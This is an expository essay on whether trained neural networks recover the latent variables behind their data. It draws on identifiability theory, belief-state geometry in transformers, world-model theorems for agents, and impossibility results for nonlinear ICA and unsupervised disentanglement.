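# Do Trained Neural Networks Recover the Latent Structure Behind Their Data? Identifiability, Implicit Bias and the Aims of Interpretability

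## Latent variables, representations and what it means to identify them

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer uses a large set of adjustable weights to compute a list of numbers, called its activations, from the numbers in the layer before. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower a loss, which measures how badly the outputs fit the training data. Usually, the loss depends only on the outputs, and nobody specifies what the layers in between should compute.

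Interpretability researchers study the inner layers of a trained network to work out how it arrives at its answers. Many hope to find the quantities that gave rise to the data, such as the objects in a photographed scene or the board position behind a list of moves in a game. Identifiability theory, which has roots in statistics and econometrics, is the mathematical study of when evidence uniquely determines such hidden quantities. A network's success at its task is not enough to show that it has recovered them, because networks with quite different inner workings can produce the same outputs.

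### Pictures of a coloured square

Suppose a computer draws pictures of one coloured square, always the same size, on a black background. Two numbers determine each picture: p, the square's horizontal position, and c, its colour on a scale from red to blue. Someone who receives only the pixels doesn't observe either number directly. Statisticians use the term "latent variables" for unobserved quantities that help generate the observed data, and a latent-variable model explains the data through them. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists other names for latent variables, including sources, factors of variation, concepts and features. The name "feature" causes confusion because interpretability researchers mostly use it for something inside the network.

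Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, model such data by drawing the latent variables z = (p, c) from a probability distribution and then applying a function g to obtain the image, x = g(z). The distribution and the function together make up the data-generating process. The paper assumes that g is invertible, so that no two settings of the latent variables give the same picture. A wall that sometimes hid the square would break this condition. It also assumes that g is nonlinear, as it is here. Averaging the pixels of two pictures, one with the square at the far left and one with it at the far right, gives two dim squares at the edges, whereas a linear g would give one square in the middle.

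A representation is the vector of activations that a network computes from an input at a chosen layer. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) collect these vectors in a matrix with one row for each input and one column for each unit, or neuron, of the layer, so a thousand pictures and a layer of two units give a thousand rows and two columns. If f is the network's computation up to that layer, then h(z) = f(g(z)) maps the latent variables to activations, and identification depends on the form of h. It might return p and c themselves, a mixture of the two, or numbers from which the position can't be recovered.

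### How close a match has to be

A drawing program can store a picture's colour as red, green and blue values or as hue, saturation and brightness, and we can't tell which from the picture because both give the same pixels. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this example to explain why theorists group equivalent descriptions together and require recovery only up to a class of transformations. Zhang and colleagues say that a representation recovers the latent variables up to a class if a single transformation from that class turns the true latent variables into the activations for every input that can occur. The more transformations the class contains, the weaker the claim of recovery. The table lists these claims from weakest to strongest, using a two-unit layer for the coloured square as the example.

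| Class of transformations | The two activations might be | What the match guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | p and c + sin(10p) | The information is present in some form |
| Invertible linear maps | p + c and c | A weighted sum of activations returns each latent variable |
| Rigid maps (rotations and reflections) | (p + c)/√2 and (c − p)/√2 | Distances and angles survive as well |
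| Signed permutations | −c and p | Each unit tracks one latent variable |

Recovering the latent variables up to an arbitrary invertible map is almost useless. The pixels are themselves an invertible function of p and c, so a network that copied its input would meet this standard. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the map to belong to a simple class, such as the linear maps.

Researchers disagree about how much a linear match between representations shows. Raghu and colleagues, as reported by Klabunde and colleagues, argued for treating linearly related representations as equivalent, because a linear layer placed directly afterwards could undo the difference without changing the network's behaviour. Kornblith and colleagues objected that this standard is uninformative when units outnumber inputs. With 500 units and 100 pictures, for example, any two full-rank representations match under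 some linear map.

Rigid maps keep the geometry of the latent space, yet single units still mix position with colour. Strictly, rigid maps also include shifts by a constant, but centring the activations on zero removes these. Recovery can usually go no further than signed permutations, since nothing in the data determines which unit should come first or whether position should count from left to right or right to left. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, instead allow permutation together with a separate positive rescaling of each coordinate. That class also pairs each unit with one latent variable, but it can change distances. Interpretability researchers call a unit that matches one latent variable monosemantic, and a unit that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

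### Weights, functions and representations

Discussions of whether a network is "identifiable" often run together its weights, the input-output function that it computes, and its representations.

Weights are the hardest to identify. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common type of hidden unit, computes max(0, wx + b) and passes the result on through an outgoing weight a. Multiplying w and b by 10 and dividing a by 10 makes the unit's activation ten times larger but leaves the network's output the same for every input. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the output unchanged, so a layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 orderings that compute the same function. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025) note in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* that, for some ReLU architectures, such rescalings and swaps are the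 only changes to the weights that preserve the function.

Their example also shows that networks can produce the same output while their hidden units behave differently. A network with one hidden unit computes γ + δσ(α + βx), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero. Setting α = β = γ = 0 and δ = 1 gives a constant output of 1/2. Setting γ = 1/2 and δ = 0 gives the same output for any α and β. The hidden unit's activation is 1/2 for every input in the first case, but in the second it can vary with x without affecting the output.

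Chatterjee and Sudijono do not consider this freedom a defect. They prove that the best-fitting network always improves on a constant guess if the average outcome depends on the input at all. But for a broad class of smooth models with identifiable parameters, including logistic regression, they construct such relationships for which the best fit is a constant.

Two networks can thus compute the same function with different representations, and in some architectures the representations can differ greatly. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) treats two-layer linear networks, where the hidden representation is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged and turns the hidden representation into GW₁x. A random walk along the solution manifold, the set of all weights that minimize the training loss, therefore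 changes the representation continuously without changing the output. These changes affect how well a linear readout can decode the hidden layer and how sensitive the network is to noise. By contrast, Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the discrepancy.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the world

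*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that most earlier work had treated as one. A model is statistically identifiable if every training run that reaches the optimum produces the same representation, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if that representation matches the latent variables of the data-generating process, again up to a simple transformation.

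Their definitions allow for small errors. Let S be the set of weight settings that minimise the expected loss, and let H be a class of transformations such as the rigid maps. Statistical identifiability up to H with tolerance ε means that for any two members of S, with representation functions f₁ and f₂, some h in H satisfies

‖f₁(x) − h(f₂(x))‖ ≤ ε

for practically every input x. For structural identifiability, write u(x) for the latent values most likely to have produced x. Then for every member of S, with representation function f, some h in H must satisfy

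‖h(f(x)) − u(x)‖ ≤ ε.

When ε = 0, the match is exact. Both definitions assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, but researchers can estimate the gap between actual runs. Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. As a fraction of the representation space's diameter, the average gap they found was 0.219 after the best permutation of units, 0.150 after the best rigid map and 0.131 after the best linear map. Allowing a wider class of maps can only shrink the gap, so a value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing which class was used.

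Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If two representations each lie within ε of the same latent variables after a rigid map, then a rigid map also brings them within 2ε of each other. The converse fails, and Nelson and colleagues give linear regression as an example. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we fit a straight line by least squares. Given enough data, every fit returns slope 1 and intercept −1/6. The result is reproducible, but it is only the straight line closest to the true parabola.

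The same can happen with the coloured square. Suppose a network with a single hidden unit learns to name the colour, and the unit tracks c in every optimal run. The runs then agree completely, but none of them represents p. The model is structurally identifiable with respect to the target u = c, but not with respect to both latent variables. Any claim of structural identifiability therefore has to specify a target, because agreement between runs does not determine one.

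Nelson and colleagues trace the separate histories of the two notions. Statistics textbooks call a parameter identifiable when different values always give different distributions, a definition that does not require the model to be true. In 1950 the econometricians Koopmans and Reiersøl asked whether only one structure within a model could have generated the observations, which presumes that the model contains the true structure. The distinction blurred in work on independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals into independent sources, because nearly all results for its linear form assume a correct model and so establish both properties at once.

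### Implicit bias

Many weight settings can fit the data equally well. Implicit bias is the training procedure's tendency to reach some of them rather than others, without any explicit term in the loss to favour them. Suppose a model predicts y as (a + b)x and the data follow y = 2x. Every pair with a + b = 2 fits perfectly, including a = 100 and b = −98. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, always changes a and b by equal amounts here, so if both start at zero, it ends at a = b = 1. All these pairs compute the same function, but in larger networks implicit bias can also favour one function over another that agrees with it on the training data and differs elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues build on the widespread observation that trained networks tend to learn functions of low complexity.

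### What interpretability researchers look for

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the field's vocabulary. A feature is a unit of a network's representation, often a direction in activation space, that researchers take to stand for one property of the input. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that reproduces a chosen behaviour. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on activations to predict some property, such as whether the square lies in the left half of the picture. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

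A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. In the one-unit network with δ = 0, a probe could read x from the hidden unit even though the output never depends on it. Barez and colleagues therefore count something as a feature only if changing it changes the network's behaviour in the expected way.

### Four premises

Klindt and colleagues explain how such tools might recover the structure of the world from a network. On their account, sparse latent variables (most of them zero in any one image) generate the data. A network trained to classify the data represents these variables up to a linear map, and sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, then separates the mixture into individual variables. This kind of inference from network to world works only if four premises all hold.

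1. The data have a definite latent structure. For the coloured square this holds by construction, but for photographs or text it needs an argument. Klindt and colleagues concede that the assumption is "somewhat controversial" and liken it to positing an ideal Platonic reality. They reply that their theory also works on the milder view that latent variables are simply properties that one can extract from the data.

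2. The training objective favours models that represent this structure. A network that only has to name colours gains nothing by keeping track of position. Klindt and colleagues therefore require that every latent variable matter for the task.

3. Training picks such models from among the equally good ones. Zhang and colleagues observe that solutions with zero training error are indistinguishable by their performance, whether or not they represent the latent variables, and they turn to implicit bias to break the tie. Most identifiability theorems say nothing about this step, since they assume unlimited data and fully converged training, as Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge.

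4. Interpretability methods can read that structure out uniquely. A representation might contain every latent variable and still admit several decompositions that reconstruct it equally well. Barez and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points, often share fewer than half of their features.

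## What a true latent model would be, and whether prediction calls for one

The program that draws the coloured square uses position p and colour c as its latent variables, but another program could store p + c and p − c, compute position and colour from them, and draw exactly the same pictures. One reason to prefer p and c is that someone can change either of them alone, for example by moving the square without repainting it. Changing only p + c or only p − c would change both position and colour. On this view, the true latent variables are the ones that someone could change separately. This is a claim about the effects of interventions, which a finished set of pictures need not reveal.

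In a large collection of Othello games, each written as a list of moves, the obvious latent variable is the position on the board, which together with the rules fixes which moves are legal. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that a predictor needs only the position, since in a game without hidden information the position determines the distribution of future moves. This is right for players who choose by position alone, for instance at random among the legal moves. But a strong player and a beginner will probably move differently from the same position, and the earlier moves give clues about which of them is playing. A model of such games therefore needs latent variables for skill, and perhaps for plans, as well as for the discs on the board.

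Internet text has no obvious list of latent variables, and "the true latent model of text" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a level of description. Consider the sentence "The kettle boiled, so Ana made tea." Physics explains why the water boiled, a fact about Ana's kitchen explains why there was a kettle, the author's purpose explains why the sentence mentions tea, and English grammar explains the order of the words. Each description accounts for regularities that the others leave out or could express only at impractical length. In principle physics covers everything, including the author, but no collection of text could determine the positions of the particles involved, and predicting the next word doesn't require them.

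The fact that text must come from some process is not enough to establish premise 1. Shai and colleagues point out that a hidden Markov model, a simple kind of generator described below, can produce any dataset of sequences if it is allowed infinitely many states. Since this is true of every dataset, it gives no reason to think that text has the particular structure that interpretability researchers hope to find.

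### Generating a sequence and predicting it

A hidden Markov model is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a token, the basic unit of a sequence, and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Shai and colleagues give a small example, the zero-one-random process, which cycles through three states, Z, O and R, in that order. Z always emits 0, O always emits 1, and R emits 0 or 1 with equal probability.

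An observer who knows these rules but joins at an unknown point has to work out which state the process is in. The observer's belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. At the start, all three states are equally likely. Suppose the first token is 0. Z always emits 0, R does so half the time and O never does, so Z is twice as likely as R to have emitted it. The process then moves from Z to O or from R to Z, so the observer now assigns probability 2/3 to O and 1/3 to Z. Repeating this update for longer sequences gives seven belief states in all.

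| Tokens seen | Probability of Z, O, R | Chance that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

The generator needs three states, but its predictor needs seven. Three of the seven give the same forecast for the next token, but the predictor can't merge them without making worse forecasts later. For example, the histories 0 1 and 1 0 give the same forecast, but if the next token is 0, the one after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

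In general, write the belief state as a row vector η, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that state i emits token x and moves to state j. After the observer sees x, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A generator with three states can require infinitely many belief states. In the Mess3 process, each state favours one of the tokens A, B and C. With the probabilities that Shai and colleagues chose, the process stays in its current state 90% of the time and emits that state's favoured token about 77% of the time. Since any token can come from any state, the observer is never certain which state the process is in. If the observer starts with equal probabilities for the three states, seeing an A changes them to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and then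 seeing a B changes them to about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Longer histories keep producing new belief states, which form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle whose corners represent the three states.

Different generators can also produce the same sequences. In the zero-one-random process, we can replace R with two states, one that always emits 0 and one that always emits 1, so that the process enters one of them at random when it leaves O. The new machine settles the random digit one step earlier, but every sequence keeps the same probability, so no amount of data could distinguish the two machines. The difference doesn't matter for prediction, because no history contains a clue about which of the two new states the process has entered, and an ideal observer therefore always gives them equal probability.

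Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate any given process. Each process still has one canonical representation, in which two histories map to the same point exactly when they give the same probabilities for the entire future. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that act on their surroundings as well as observe them. This changes what premise 2 can mean. Optimal prediction calls for a definite structure, but that structure summarises what the past reveals about the future and does not determine the process's internal workings. The impossibility theorems in the next section establish the same ambiguity for continuous latent variables.

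### Belief states in trained networks

Shai and colleagues tested whether trained networks contain this structure. They trained a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, only on tokens from the Mess3 process. It had four layers, a context of ten tokens and a 64-dimensional residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its results. After training, they calculated the correct belief state for every possible input and fitted a linear map from the final activations to these belief states. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, including when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled the pairing of inputs and belief states, the mapped activations collapsed to a point at the centre.

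In Mess3, however, the next-token forecast determines the belief state, so a network that represented only forecasts would pass the same test. The researchers therefore trained a second transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then a third that equals 1 only if the first two differ. This process has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token forecast. Distances between points in the network's representation matched distances between the true belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-token forecasts much less closely (R² = 0.31). The close match appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all the layers.

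A transformer can predict well without representing belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite one with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without such a representation. Their own result is therefore evidence about what training selects, and it supports premise 3 as well as premise 2. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention, which combines information from different positions, carries out a parallel version of the observer's updating calculation.

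Some processes have no finite hidden Markov model but can be described compactly with the mathematics of a single quantum bit. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and recurrent networks on sequences from such a process. The activations matched the quantum description better than they matched the best classical approximation with a memory of three tokens. The networks run on ordinary hardware, and the quantum state is a compact way to calculate predictions, whatever mechanism produced the sequences.

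A bias toward compact representations can also make a network less accurate. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five independent processes whose outputs were merged into single tokens, so nothing in the data marked the five parts. A belief state over all combinations of hidden states varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas five separate belief states need only 10. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations, and larger models with room for all 242 also learned the compact form. They then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the five beliefs depend on one another, so keeping them separate loses information. The activations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They expanded only later, and with little noise they stayed compact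 throughout training. A bias toward separate parts therefore helps a network recover the latent structure when the parts are independent, but can lead to the wrong structure when they aren't.

The experiments so far trained each network on the process it was tested on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead prompted six existing language models with sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes fitted at 1,000 positions and tested at 4,000 others recovered the belief states, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers overwrote the part of the activations that encoded the belief state, the models' forecasts moved towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief had no such effect.

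The evidence is somewhat weaker than these fits suggest. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models already predicted well. In three of their four families, probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences in which each token depended at most on the one before, so only the margin above that baseline counts as evidence. Since the belief state includes the next-token forecast, the interventions don't show that the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

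There is much less evidence for ordinary text, where nobody knows the generator. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search for belief-like shapes among sparse-autoencoder features, in which only one cluster passed both a predictive and a causal test. In their 2024 paper, Shai and colleagues conceded that belief states for language or a realistic board game would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A network would have to compress them, and the theory does not yet specify what the network would discard. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the theory also does not predict how a network will treat sequences unlike those it trained on.

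### Why capable agents might need a world model

A defender of the original goal can now offer some support for each premise. Drawing programs and board games produce data with definite latent structure, and text describes a world that contains plenty of it. Optimal prediction requires belief states. Training tends to represent them linearly and in separate parts, though minimizing the loss requires neither, and a linear probe can then read them. The last premise has the weakest support, because in nearly all these experiments the researchers knew the generator and chose which variables to train the probe to find.

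A more ambitious argument for premise 2 concerns what an agent must know to cope with change. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and therefore what would happen if someone intervened on one of them. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider interventions that alter a variable without reference to the others, for instance by fixing its value. They prove that, for almost all decision problems of a certain type, the optimal policies under all random mixtures of such interventions determine the full causal model of everything that influences success. If the agent's expected success is slightly below the best possible, its policies determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links.

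The proof finds the points where the best decision changes. For example, suppose a doctor scores a point for correctly judging whether a patient has a disease, but has no information about individual patients. Before the patients arrive, someone cures a random fraction q of them and tells the doctor q. If the doctor's best answer switches from "ill" to "healthy" when q reaches 0.375, then exactly half the patients are ill at that point, so the original rate was 0.5 / 0.625, or 80%. If preventing exposure to some infection moves the switching point, then exposure influences the disease. When a doctor answers well under every such change, the answers are enough to infer how the causes work.

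Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make a similar argument about agents that pursue many different goals in one environment. The agent might have to try a switch 100 times, having committed itself beforehand either to at most k successes or to more than k. If a competent agent changes its commitment when k passes about 30, the switch must work roughly 30% of the time. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and let P̂ be the estimate that one can extract from the agent's choices. If the agent achieves every goal of up to n steps with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, then

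|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 1/2 and δ = 0.1, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.105 for goals of up to 51 steps and at most 0.0105 for goals of up to 5,001 steps. Richens and colleagues tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the extracted model still fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

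The result doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave optimally while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, so there are no latent variables to discover. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and choose partly at random. But according to *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), that extension still defines goals over fully observed states.

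Nayebi examines agents that bet on their own future observations instead. Low regret shows that such an agent's memory separates histories that call for opposite, confident bets, but not that the agent has found the true dynamics, because different hidden dynamics can lead to the same observable behaviour. The zero-one-random example led to the same conclusion, since an ideal predictor had to track the evidence but had no reason to prefer one of the two machines. All these theorems concern information that one can extract from an agent's behaviour. They don't establish that the agent stores a causal model in any particular form or plans with one.

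### Whether pretraining meets the conditions

Developers pretrain language models to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Richens and Everitt's theorem applies only to a system that performs well under every local change to every relevant variable, and a low loss on more text from the same sources is much weaker evidence that a system has learned a causal model. They add that if the training data don't determine a causal model, no system can learn it from those data, or generalise in ways that require it. For instance, samples of two correlated variables generally don't reveal which one causes the other. Text is better than passive observation because it includes reports of experiments and of life under very different conditions, but we don't know whether it includes enough of them.

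*CausalNTP* (2026) studies the question in an artificial world of causally linked variables. The most important factor was whether the training data included counterfactuals for every category of variable, meaning examples of what would have followed had a variable taken another value. When the data did, next-token training guaranteed that the model attended to the direct causes of whatever it was predicting. Ignoring irrelevant variables also required a preference for simple solutions, which larger models and datasets usually strengthen.

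A test with board games gave a mixed result. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024) tested a transformer on sequences of random legal moves in Othello and chess, after training it on real games played to win. The model was likely to propose legal moves where its attention pattern encoded a causal structure with high confidence. Where it proposed illegal moves, it had also failed to capture such a structure. The shift from purposeful to random play is only one of the many changes that Richens and Everitt's theorem requires an agent to handle.

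The theorem about general agents applies even less directly to pretraining, because a next-token predictor has no goals to pursue. Its probabilities can be read from its output instead of inferred from its choices, but they are probabilities of tokens, not of the events the text describes. Training a model by trial and error on long tasks would come closer to the theorem's conditions, though only for the tasks and environments that the training covers.

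### Goals that ask for less

John Wentworth and David Lorell, two alignment researchers, ask when one observer can translate another's latent variables, without requiring either set to be the true one. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probability of everything they might observe but explain it with different latent variables. Each chooses latent variables that mediate between the parts of the observations, meaning that the parts are statistically independent given the latent variables. Alice's are "natural" if they are also redundant, so that each part alone is enough to determine them. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent variables are then a function of any mediating latent variables Bob might choose. This is because Bob's must capture any information that two parts share, which includes Alice's latent variables, since each part determines them. Without further assumptions,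 only natural latent variables have this guarantee.

The coloured square satisfies both conditions. If we cut every picture in two along a horizontal line through the middle of the square, each half shows the position and the colour, and once we know these, neither half gives any more information about the other. Any latent variables that explain why the halves match must therefore determine p and c. But the translation can be as complicated as the map from p and c to p and c + sin(10p), so the theorem guarantees only the weakest kind of match in the previous section's table.

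Many quantities are not natural in this sense. Rolls of a loaded die are independent given its bias, but one roll reveals very little about the bias. If the observations are instead two batches of a thousand rolls, each batch reveals much more, and the theorem allows for the small errors that remain. But it also assumes that the observers make identical predictions, and in some cases a small disagreement can break the guarantee, although a variant based on algorithmic information theory avoids part of this problem. A person and a network will rarely agree exactly. They must also divide the observations into the same parts, and each part alone may not reveal much of what people care about, such as an author's intention.

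Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, still aim to recover concepts, but only those that someone has chosen. They explicitly don't assume that their latent vector Z is the mechanism behind the data. A simple concept is a direction a in the latent space. For example, the images with a given intensity of red are those for which the weighted sum ⟨a, Z⟩ has a given value. The researcher starts with a general dataset and adds others filtered by concept, such as a set containing only dark red objects. The filtering may be noisy, and the data may be any invertible, differentiable function of Z.

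Under mild further assumptions, Rajendran and colleagues prove that n + 2 datasets are enough to recover the values of n concepts, each up to a shift and a rescaling. Most guarantees for recovering the whole latent vector require about as many datasets as the vector has dimensions. Recovering three concepts from a thousand-dimensional space would therefore take five datasets instead of roughly a thousand.

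The reduction depends on the assumption that the concepts are linear in the latent space. Rajendran and colleagues base this assumption on experiments with trained networks and do not derive it. Their application to language models likewise assumes that the model already represents truthfulness linearly. The filtered datasets contain no information about directions outside the chosen concepts, so the method can't reveal a variable that nobody thought to look for.

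## Why fitting the data does not determine the latent variables

Continuous latent variables have the same problem as the two machines behind the zero-one-random process. Given any two or more independent continuous latent variables, we can construct infinitely many alternatives that mix the originals, have exactly the same distribution and account for the observations equally well. The proof is easiest to follow for Gaussian variables, where rotating the originals is enough.

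### Rotating two Gaussian variables

Suppose the drawing program picks the square's position p and colour c independently, each from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of a pair (p, c) is the product of two bell curves:

(1/2π) exp(−(p² + c²)/2).

The probability density of a pair (p, c) depends only on p² + c², its squared distance from the point (0, 0), so a plot of many pairs would form a cloud that looks the same from every direction.

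Now rotate the cloud by 45 degrees, using the new variables

u = (p − c)/√2 and v = (p + c)/√2.

The point (1, 0) moves to about (0.71, 0.71), still at distance 1 from the centre. Every other point also keeps its distance from the centre, since u² + v² = p² + c². The rotation doesn't stretch or squeeze any region either, so the density of (u, v) is (1/2π) exp(−(u² + v²)/2), the same formula as before. This is again a product of two bell curves, so u and v are independent standard Gaussian variables.

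The previous section's alternative program stores u and v, which are mixtures of position and colour. If it drew them from these bell curves, it would produce every picture exactly as often as the original program does. Even an observer who knew that the latent variables were independent and Gaussian could not tell from the pictures whether they were p and c, u and v, or p and c rotated by some other angle.

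Statisticians met this problem long ago in factor analysis, which models observed variables as weighted sums of latent ones. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain it by counting. If the data are Gaussian, their means and covariances describe the distribution completely. With ten latent and ten observed variables, there are 100 weights to find, but the data provide only 55 variances and covariances, which are too few to determine the weights.

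For weighted sums, the problem disappears if at most one of the latent variables is Gaussian. For example, pairs of independent uniform variables fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. Near the diamond's left and right corners, the vertical coordinate must be close to zero, so the two coordinates are no longer independent. Requiring independence therefore identifies the original axes, up to order, sign and scale.

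### Other distributions

A nonlinear generator removes this protection. Suppose p and c are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. We can still construct an alternative pair in three steps.

1. Replace each value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile. For example, 0.84 lies at the 84th percentile of the uniform distribution, and 1 lies at about the 84th percentile of the standard bell curve.
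2. Rotate the resulting pair by 45 degrees, as before.
3. Replace each new value with the uniform value at the same percentile.

| Position and colour | Gaussian values | After rotation | Alternative latent variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.84, 0.50 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.76, 0.76 |
| 0.84, 0.84 | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 0.50, 0.92 |

The rotation leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so the last step returns two independent uniform variables, just like p and c. Every step is reversible, so a program could store these new variables instead and still draw the same pictures. But each new variable mixes p and c, so repainting the square without moving it, as between the last two rows, changes both new variables.

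The same recipe works for other continuous distributions. Let F convert each latent variable to its percentile, let Φ do the same for a standard Gaussian variable, and let R be the rotation. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, write the alternative to z as

F⁻¹(Φ(RΦ⁻¹(F(z)))).

They credit this Gaussian version to later authors, but the general result is older. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999) that infinitely many solutions always exist when nothing restricts the function from latent variables to observations.

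Some alternatives change only part of the latent space. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which points are spread evenly over a square and a disc in the middle is twisted. Each point in the disc turns by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, from about 186 degrees near the centre to almost zero near the edge. Points outside the disc stay where they are, and the points as a whole remain evenly spread. This twist satisfied every assumption of a theorem by Wang and Jordan, which had concluded that the latent variables were identifiable, so Wang and Jordan added a further assumption.

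All these alternatives are invertible functions of the true latent variables, so they preserve all the information. The data therefore guarantee only the weakest kind of match in the first section's table. If the generator is linear and the latent variables are Gaussian, the alternatives can differ from the true variables by only a rotation, and a linear probe trained on labelled examples could still recover p and c. If the map between the two sets of variables is nonlinear, even a linear probe may fail.

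### What the proof assumes

The argument works only if there are at least two continuous, independent latent variables. Any smooth invertible function can serve as the generator, so the candidate models always include the rotated version. The learner receives only separate draws from one fixed distribution, with no extra information such as labels, time order or a record of interventions. The argument already assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so a bigger dataset or longer training would not help.

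Changing these conditions can change the conclusion. Hyvärinen and others later proved that the latent variables can be identifiable when the data have time structure, which violates the assumption of separate draws, or when the generator is restricted.

Dropping the assumption that the latent variables are independent, by contrast, doesn't help identify them. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s. Take people's heights and weights, and replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is uniform at every height, so it is independent of height. We could also keep weight and replace height with its percentile among people of the same weight. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) remarks that if independence is the only criterion, any observed variable could count as one of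 the components. The construction works whether or not the true latent variables were independent. Gresele and colleagues conclude that the latent variables cannot be identified from separate draws even if their distribution is known, whatever that distribution is.

### A large test on images

In the late 2010s, many researchers hoped to learn "disentangled" representations from unlabelled images, in which changing one underlying factor, such as an object's colour, changes only one coordinate. Most of them used variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. A penalty pushes those numbers towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which stays the same under any rotation.

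Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) applied the impossibility argument to unsupervised disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They proved that any set of two or more independent latent variables with a density can be transformed into infinitely many alternative sets with the same distribution, in which every new variable depends on every old one almost everywhere. Suppose a method finds a perfectly disentangled representation for one generator. A generator that uses an alternative set can produce the same images, so the method would return the same representation, which would be completely entangled with respect to the alternative variables.

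They also trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, six penalty strengths, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. The datasets showed simple shapes and objects whose true factors were known, so they could score each representation. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest, and a model with a bad setting could outscore one with a good setting if its seed was luckier.

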